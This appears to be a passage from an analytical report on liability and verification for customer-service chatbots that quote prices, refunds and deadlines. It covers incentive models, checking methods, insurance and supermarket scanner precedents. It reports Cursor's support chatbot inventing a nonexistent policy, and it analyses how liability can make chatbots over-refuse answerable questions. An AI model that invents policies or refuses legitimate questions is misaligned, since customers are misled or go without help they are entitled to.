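The letters differ from those in the earlier example. *L* is now the amount of work done by AI, and 1 − *τ* measures how far that work departs from what people want. The last term is the extra share of work that becomes verifiable when total effort *V* rises a little. The company's internalised share is *ϑ*. The ideal effort for society solves the equation with *ϑ* = 1, so any lower share leads to too little checking, and a share near zero leads to almost none. If the cost of effort rises with its square and the other terms are constant, a company with a 20% share puts in a fifth of the ideal effort.

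Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, compulsory insurance and requirements to keep audit trails. All three would raise *ϑ*, though insurance would do so only if the premium depended on how well the company checks. A fixed premium would leave the company with no reason to prevent the next error. Insurance may also be hard to buy. Bauer reports that insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

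The prediction that any share below 100% produces too little checking depends on the company being able to adjust its effort in tiny increments, but a company often has to buy a whole piece of software or none. In the earlier example, a company with a 60% share buys both checks, which is the best choice for society, although its customers still bear 40% of the remaining losses. Partial liability is enough if the company's share is above the threshold for the most expensive worthwhile check.

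In the model, verification is also scarce expert labour. Its cost rises with wages and with the time it takes to learn whether an answer was right, and falls as checkers gain experience. This is a reasonable description of checking pension advice, where a mistake may not surface for twenty years. It fits a delivery fee poorly, because software can compare the fee with a database in milliseconds. Most prices and deadlines can be checked the same way, so companies can't blame a shortage of experts for failing to check them.

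Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI, because both may make the same mistakes, which would give the company false confidence. This danger is real if a second language model only judges whether a quoted price sounds plausible. Using ordinary software to look up the price makes the danger much smaller, though the software still has to identify which product the chatbot was quoting.

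Finally, the model assumes that one company's checking helps all the others by producing tools, precedents and shared knowledge. If so, a company that had to pay for its own customers' losses would still check too little, because it would ignore the benefit to everyone else. The equation avoids this problem only because *ϑ* is a share of the loss to all of society. A shop that compares quotes with its own price list helps few people besides its own customers, so ordinary liability comes much closer to solving the problem for wrong figures than for AI in general. The paper doesn't estimate *ϑ* for any industry, and the surveys of consumer complaints are still the best evidence of how low it might be.

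### Vaguer answers and withdrawn chatbots

For a company that fears liability for stating wrong prices, the cheapest precaution is to state no prices. It might have its chatbot reply that "fees may apply", or remove the chatbot and send everyone to a telephone queue. Customers would then lose the chatbot's correct answers too.

The earlier comparison of negligence and strict liability left out what customers gain from the chatbot. If each chat saves the customer waiting time worth just ten cents, customers gain $100,000 a year. With the company's $60,000 added and the $70,000 for checks and remaining losses subtracted, the chatbot is worth $90,000 a year to society. A strictly liable company that bears every loss would still withdraw it, because the company would be $10,000 worse off. Under negligence, it would keep the chatbot and both checks. This is a good argument for negligence, unless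 the company can recover some of the customers' benefit by charging slightly more or attracting more business.

The same reasoning applies to individual answers. Whether guessing is worthwhile depends on the penalty for being wrong, as it does with the test scores that Kalai and colleagues analysed. Suppose a correct answer saves the company a $1 phone call, while a wrong answer saves nothing and costs the customer $40. If *p* is the chance of being right, the company gains from answering when *p* > (1 − *p*) × 40*s*.

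With a share of 10%, the company wants the chatbot to answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right. With a share of 100%, that threshold rises to 97.6%. If the customer also saves $1 of waiting time, the best threshold for society is 95.2%, which the company would choose at a share of 50%. With a lower share, the chatbot answers too often, and with a higher one it refuses questions it should answer.

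So the objection is right that full liability can make a chatbot too cautious. But the harm is small in this example, because the excess caution affects only questions with a 95.2% to 97.6% chance of a correct answer. A company with a 10% share answers every question with a chance above 80%, and about one in five answers near that threshold is wrong. The survey data suggest that shares well below 50% are common for small losses, so too much guessing is the more likely problem for those losses. Large fines, multiplied damages and broad injunctions could make excess caution the bigger problem, particularly for small companies that can't afford a reliable connection to their records.

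Some vagueness is also illegal, such as when a British seller leaves a compulsory fee out of a price. A chatbot that says it doesn't know, and links to the page with the answer, does much less harm than one that hints at a low fee.

Strict liability is unlikely to make many companies withdraw chatbots that state figures the company already has on file, because software can insert the number instead of letting the language model write it. That costs little and makes the answer more precise. Advice about a mortgage or a tax return has no single record to check against, so a negligence rule with a clear standard for testing and review would do more than strict liability to keep useful answers available.

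## How do companies check figures, and has liability changed what they do?

Companies can check a chatbot's figures in several ways that vary widely in strictness and cost. The loosest method only gives the language model better material to read, while one of the strictest has an employee check the chatbot's answers before they reach the customer. Researchers have mostly measured methods that add more language models. Hardly anyone has published measurements of the methods best suited to prices and deadlines, so the case for those methods rests mainly on how they work.

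### Retrieval, lookup and calculation

Most deployers already use retrieval from approved documents, which is cheap and fast. But the model still writes the figure itself, and the Korean financial chatbot often hallucinated even with retrieval.

Telling a chatbot to stick to its documents costs a company almost nothing, but it had very little effect in one test. *HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) compared five versions of a chatbot that advises Indian consumers about complaints against companies, all using the same small language model and legal documents. Another language model played the customer in 30 conversations with each version, and an automated detector counted the unsupported statements. Strict instructions not to speculate reduced these from 0.82 per reply with plain retrieval to 0.77, but the number of conversations with at least one unsupported statement rose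 from 18 to 19.

A stricter method uses ordinary software to supply the numbers. The model writes a sentence with a gap and names the item that belongs there, such as the price of a certain bicycle. The software then looks up the price and fills the gap. It can also block any reply that contains a number from elsewhere. The main expense is connecting the chatbot to the company's records and maintaining that connection.

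This removes miscopied and invented digits, but the model can still request the wrong record, as the chatbot in the *CARE* case did, or the price before tax. It can also put a correct amount in a misleading sentence, for example by leaving out that the refund is only for unworn clothes. And if the record itself is wrong, the customer gets the wrong figure.

Some figures, such as the refund on half an order, aren't in any record and have to be calculated. The model passes the inputs to a program that someone has written and tested. The program's arithmetic is reliable, but if the programmer misunderstood the refund rule, every customer gets the same wrong answer. That error can do more damage than a language model's occasional mistake, but it is much easier to find because one test case reveals it. The remaining risk is that the model supplies the wrong inputs, for example by leaving out a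 loan's $200 fee.

### A second model as checker

Anaokar and colleagues' other three versions made three or four model calls per reply instead of two to reduce errors, so customers would presumably wait longer. In one, the model edited its own draft before the customer saw it, which cut unsupported statements by 45%, to 0.45 per reply. Another split the draft into separate claims and compared each with the documents, which cut unsupported statements by 28%. The best version divided the work among four roles modelled on a law office, from receptionist to drafter. It cut unsupported statements by 49%, but 14 of its 30 conversations still contained at least one.

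The ranking of the three is uncertain because the detector made many mistakes. In a human review, only about 55% of the statements it flagged were real hallucinations, though it found 81% to 94% of the real ones, depending on the model it ran on. It correctly flagged two telephone numbers for a consumer commission that appeared in none of the retrieved documents, but wrongly flagged an email address the user had typed earlier in the conversation. A shop's checker could make the same mistake with an amount the customer had mentioned.

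False alarms become a bigger problem as a chatbot makes fewer errors. If 1% of 10,000 answers are wrong, a checker that catches 94% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones will flag 94 wrong answers and 495 correct ones. This works well if employees review the flagged answers, since they read 589 instead of 10,000. But if the company blocks every flagged answer, it withholds 495 correct answers to stop 94 wrong ones.

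Anaokar and colleagues report that running the detector took about two and a half times as much text processing as running the plain chatbot. That may be reasonable for a mortgage question but excessive for a question about a delivery fee. A second model also can't catch an error in the documents that both models read.

### Limits, human approval and audits

A company can also reduce what it has to check by limiting what the chatbot may promise. Limits set only through instructions work only if the model follows them. A limit built into the software is firmer. For example, the software might block any credit above €25. This caps the cost of an error in the credits the system issues, but doesn't make errors less frequent, and the chatbot may still promise a customer a credit that it can't issue. Tight limits also mean that customers with unusual questions have to wait for an employee.

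Human approval means an employee reads the draft before the customer does. Blanchard and colleagues describe it as an independent check on some answers, but they cite no measurement of how many wrong prices it stops. At 30 seconds per answer, checking a million answers takes about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for roughly five full-time employees, and every customer has to wait for an employee to be free. Most companies would therefore reserve it for large or unusual amounts.

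Employees make mistakes too, and BMW Toronto's wrong offer began with one. A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct drafts may not read the next one closely.

In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before use, for example before a customer saw a chatbot's reply. About as many said employees checked a fifth of the output or less. The question covered every use of generative AI, including marketing images, so the shares for customer service could be quite different.

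An audit of stored conversations comes too late for a customer who has already acted on a wrong figure, but it lets the company find and repay that customer. Small samples usually miss rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 contains a wrong figure, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. For a 95% chance, the company needs a sample of about 3,000. Software can check every quoted price if the company keeps its old price lists, but people still have to read the advice, so the company can check only a sample of it.

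### One refund question

On 30 November, a customer asks a clothes shop's chatbot whether they can still return a coat and how much they will get back. The customer has logged in, so the software finds their orders. Two of the orders include a coat, so the chatbot asks which coat the customer means.

The customer picks the grey one. According to the record, the courier delivered it on 3 November and the customer paid €96 after a discount. The returns policy allows 30 days from delivery and deducts €5 for return postage. Ordinary code calculates that the last day for returns is 3 December and the refund is €91. The model drafts a reply with gaps for the date and the amount, and the software fills them in.

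A second model then compares the draft with the policy and finds that it doesn't say the coat must still have its tags. The first model adds this condition. The shop requires an employee's approval only for refunds above €200, so the reply goes out within seconds. The shop stores the reply with the order record and the current version of the policy so that a later audit can repeat the calculation.

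The answer could still be wrong. If the courier marked the parcel as delivered on 3 November but left it with a neighbour until the 5th, the customer may have until 5 December, and every check will confirm the deadline counted from the 3rd. Only the customer can notice this, so the reply should include the delivery date the shop used.

### What companies did after an error

In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that it logged them out whenever they switched devices. Some emailed customer support and got a reply from "Sam", who said this was expected under a new login policy. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Sam was a chatbot and the policy did not exist. According to eWeek, a security update had caused the logouts. The invented policy seemed to limit each subscription to one device, so the error was similar to stating a wrong number. Some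 users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

Cursor's co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised publicly. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes him as saying that the company had refunded the user who raised the issue and now labelled AI replies as AI-generated. Cursor continued to use AI as the first filter for support emails. Labelling addresses one of the customers' complaints, that they weren't told AI wrote the replies, but it doesn't make a false policy any less likely. Truell mentioned no new check on the chatbot's answers in his published remarks.

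Other companies reacted differently. BMW Toronto narrowed its chatbot's role, and Aesthetify added its one-word filter. The Chevrolet dealer in the one-dollar Tahoe case reportedly took its chatbot offline. When *Moffatt* made the news in February 2024, the technology site Ars Technica could find no chatbot on Air Canada's website. After journalists showed in March 2024 that New York City's chatbot for business owners gave illegal advice, the city kept it online but strengthened the warning.

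| Deployer | Main known response |
|---|---|
| Cursor | Labelled AI replies and refunded one user |
| New York City | Strengthened the warning |
| BMW Toronto | Returned buy-back offers to staff |
| Aesthetify | Switched the chatbot off, then added a filter |
| Chevrolet dealer | Apparently withdrew the chatbot |
| Air Canada | Apparently withdrew the chatbot |

Only Aesthetify is known to have added a check on the chatbot's output. None of the six announced that it would compare its chatbot's answers with the company's own records. Companies rarely publish such details, so some may have done this without announcing it.

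Aesthetify also shows the clearest sign of responding to legal pressure, since it acted after a warning letter from a consumer association. Cursor and BMW Toronto responded to bad publicity, with no court involved. These six cases are a poor sample because they all attracted journalists, and a company that checks its figures well is unlikely to appear in the news.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, looked at far more cases. They took 9,705 entries from three AI incident databases, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to classify the reported responses in 6,893 of them. They started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks, but had to add categories for restricting a system, legal action, financial measures and denial. Those additions account for about 40% of all the labels, so the standard advice on preventing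 AI failures omits much of what the press reports after one. But the study covers all kinds of AI, counts announced responses without confirming that anyone carried them out, and doesn't measure whether a response worked.

Companies have become more aware of the risk. According to The Conference Board, a business research group, 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in their 2025 annual reports, up from 12% in 2023. These disclosures protect a company against shareholder lawsuits, but a company can make them without changing its chatbot.

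### Insurance

Insurers could push companies to check their AI's figures by refusing to cover those that don't. In May 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, began to offer policies for failures of AI tools. The policies, developed by the start-up Armilla, pay damages and legal fees if a customer or another third party sues, according to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a newspaper report on Armilla's website.

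Armilla tests the model before offering cover, and the policy pays only if the model later gets worse. CX Today's *First-of-Its-Kind Insurance Targets Costly AI Hallucinations in Customer Service and Beyond* gives the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. According to The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies*, an error like Air Canada's would be covered only if the chatbot had performed far below expectations.

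If a chatbot with an expected accuracy of 95% gives 5,000 wrong answers in 100,000, it has performed as expected, and the company bears those losses. The policy is therefore better suited to a bad software update than to everyday errors. This is good for customers because the company still has a reason to prevent everyday errors. It also has a reason to keep measuring accuracy, since it would struggle to prove a decline without measurements.

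Ordinary business insurance has moved towards excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. According to the law firm Fenwick, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. A narrower form, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury.

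Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* explains that the exclusions are optional and define generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses". That includes chatbots. A lawyer told Insurance Journal in July that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026).

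These exclusions matter less to a company whose chatbot states a wrong figure than to one whose chatbot defames someone. A customer who pays €100 too much has suffered no injury or property damage. Personal and advertising injury coverage applies to a list of wrongs such as defamation, and the standard policy already excluded wrong prices in advertisements.

A company that wants cover for customers' financial losses usually needs errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays for mistakes in a service. That cover may narrow too, because the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for such policies in 2025.

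An exclusion leaves the company with the risk, which gives it a reason to check its figures but doesn't require it to test anything. Fenwick compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers first excluded hacking losses from general policies and then sold separate cover. Cyber insurers later required many customers to protect their accounts with a second login step. AI insurers could similarly require software to compare quoted prices with a database, but general liability insurers have so far mostly excluded the risk.

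### What happened with supermarket scanners

There is little direct evidence on chatbots, so the best comparison may be the checkout scanner. The scanner reads a barcode and the shop's computer looks up the price, much like a chatbot that takes its figures from a database. American officials spent years measuring how often the scanned price differed from the price on the shelf.

For the Federal Trade Commission's *Price Check* (1996), inspectors in seven states checked 17,298 items in 294 stores. (The report's summary gives 17,928, apparently with two digits swapped.) The scanned price was wrong for 4.82% of the items, too high for 2.24% and too low for 2.58%. Older studies had found that cashiers who typed in prices got 4.4% to 16% of them wrong. Prices from the database were wrong less often than typed ones, but the improvement was smaller than one might expect, given that scanners hardly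 ever misread a barcode.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Price Check II* (1998) helps explain why. Among overcharges on goods that were not on sale, 53% came from a wrong price on the shelf or item and only 20% from a wrong price in the computer. Employees had to keep thousands of labels consistent with a database that changed every week. A company that connects its chatbot to its price database will likewise have to keep its web pages and policy documents consistent with that database.

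The second study was much larger, covering 107,096 items in 1,033 stores across 36 states and the US Virgin Islands. The error rate was 3.35%. The usual standard for passing an inspection is that at least 98% of prices are correct, and 71% of inspections met it, compared with 45% in the first study.

The two studies don't show that publicity and fines in the years between them caused the improvement. The studies covered different stores in different states, and inspectors chose the items differently. Stores had also begun to use hand-held scanners, which make it easier to check shelf labels. The Federal Trade Commission warned that the 1998 results could not represent the whole country.

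Results from Seattle in the Federal Trade Commission's first report are more suggestive. The city began regular inspections in 1994. Six chains that repeatedly failed had to agree to inspect themselves often and put someone in charge of pricing. By 1996 the error rate had fallen from 6.7% to 3.7%. Overcharges fell from 4% to 1.4%, so undercharges fell only from 2.7% to 2.3%.

Better equipment should have reduced overcharges and undercharges by similar proportions, but fines and complaints mostly concern overcharges, which fell by about two-thirds. Stores already had a reason to prevent undercharges, because they bore that loss themselves. The economic model of liability would predict this result, though Seattle had no comparison city and the inspectors may not have visited the same stores each year.

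Michigan law rewards shoppers who catch pricing errors. A store that overcharges must refund the difference, and it can avoid a lawsuit by adding a bonus of ten times that amount, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $5, according to the State of Michigan. The shopper needs a receipt and has 30 days to claim, and the store then has two days to pay. If it refuses, the shopper can sue for the loss or $250, whichever is greater, plus up to $300 in lawyers' fees, according to Michigan State University's *Michigan item pricing law may have changed*. The bonus is older than the current law, which dates from 2011.

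The average overcharge in food stores in 1998 was 66 cents. A Michigan store would pay $5.66, including a $5 bonus, to each shopper who claimed over such an error, so it would lose money if more than about 12% of the affected shoppers claimed. Without the bonus, it would come out ahead unless every affected shopper claimed. The $5 cap on the bonus weakens the incentive to avoid overcharging for expensive goods. On a $50 overcharge, the store pays $55, so it loses money only if at least 91% of shoppers claim.

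Michigan's Attorney General told the Federal Trade Commission that the bounty encouraged stores to keep prices accurate, and had distributed about 100,000 leaflets about it. There seems to be no published comparison of error rates before and after the bounty, or between Michigan and similar states, so its effect is unknown. The state still advertises the bounty, most recently in the Attorney General's *State Attorney General Re-Issues Consumer Alert on Scanner Law Protections* (2024).

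Researchers know more about the cost of a different rule. Until 2011 Michigan also required a price tag on most individual items, so that shoppers could spot errors at the checkout. *When Little Things Mean a Lot* (Bergen, Levy and colleagues, 2008) compared supermarket prices in New York, which had such a law, with prices in New Jersey, which did not. It also covered Connecticut, which exempted stores with electronic shelf labels linked to the store's computer. Prices were 20 to 25 cents per item higher under the tag laws than in New Jersey, about ten times the highest estimate of the benefit. In stores with electronic labels, they were about 10 cents higher.

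Bergen and colleagues could not rule out that shops simply cost more to run in New York. But the difference between the benefit and the cost is so large that the conclusion would probably hold even with a fair amount of error. In the 1998 study, overcharges in food stores averaged less than one cent per item checked. A law requiring an employee to approve every figure from a chatbot could have the same problem, since it would add a cost to every answer to prevent a few small losses. Connecticut's exemption is the better model, because it rewarded stores for linking the displayed price to the database.

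Pricing errors persisted despite penalties and technology. *An examination of pricing accuracy at retail stores that use scanners* (Clodfelter, 2004) found an error rate of 3.86% in nine states, though the rate declined over the four years of the study. *The Accuracy of Scanned Prices* (Hardesty, Goodstein and colleagues, 2014) analysed 231,760 products scanned over 15 years. Dawn's *Even checkout scanners make mistakes* (2014) reports that 4.08% of the prices in that data, which came from Washington state, were wrong.

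Error rates were higher in wealthy neighbourhoods. The researchers suggested that stores may take more care where shoppers watch prices closely. If so, stores check more carefully when customers are more likely to notice errors, even under the same law. But shops in wealthy areas may also differ in other ways, such as stocking more products, so this evidence is only suggestive.
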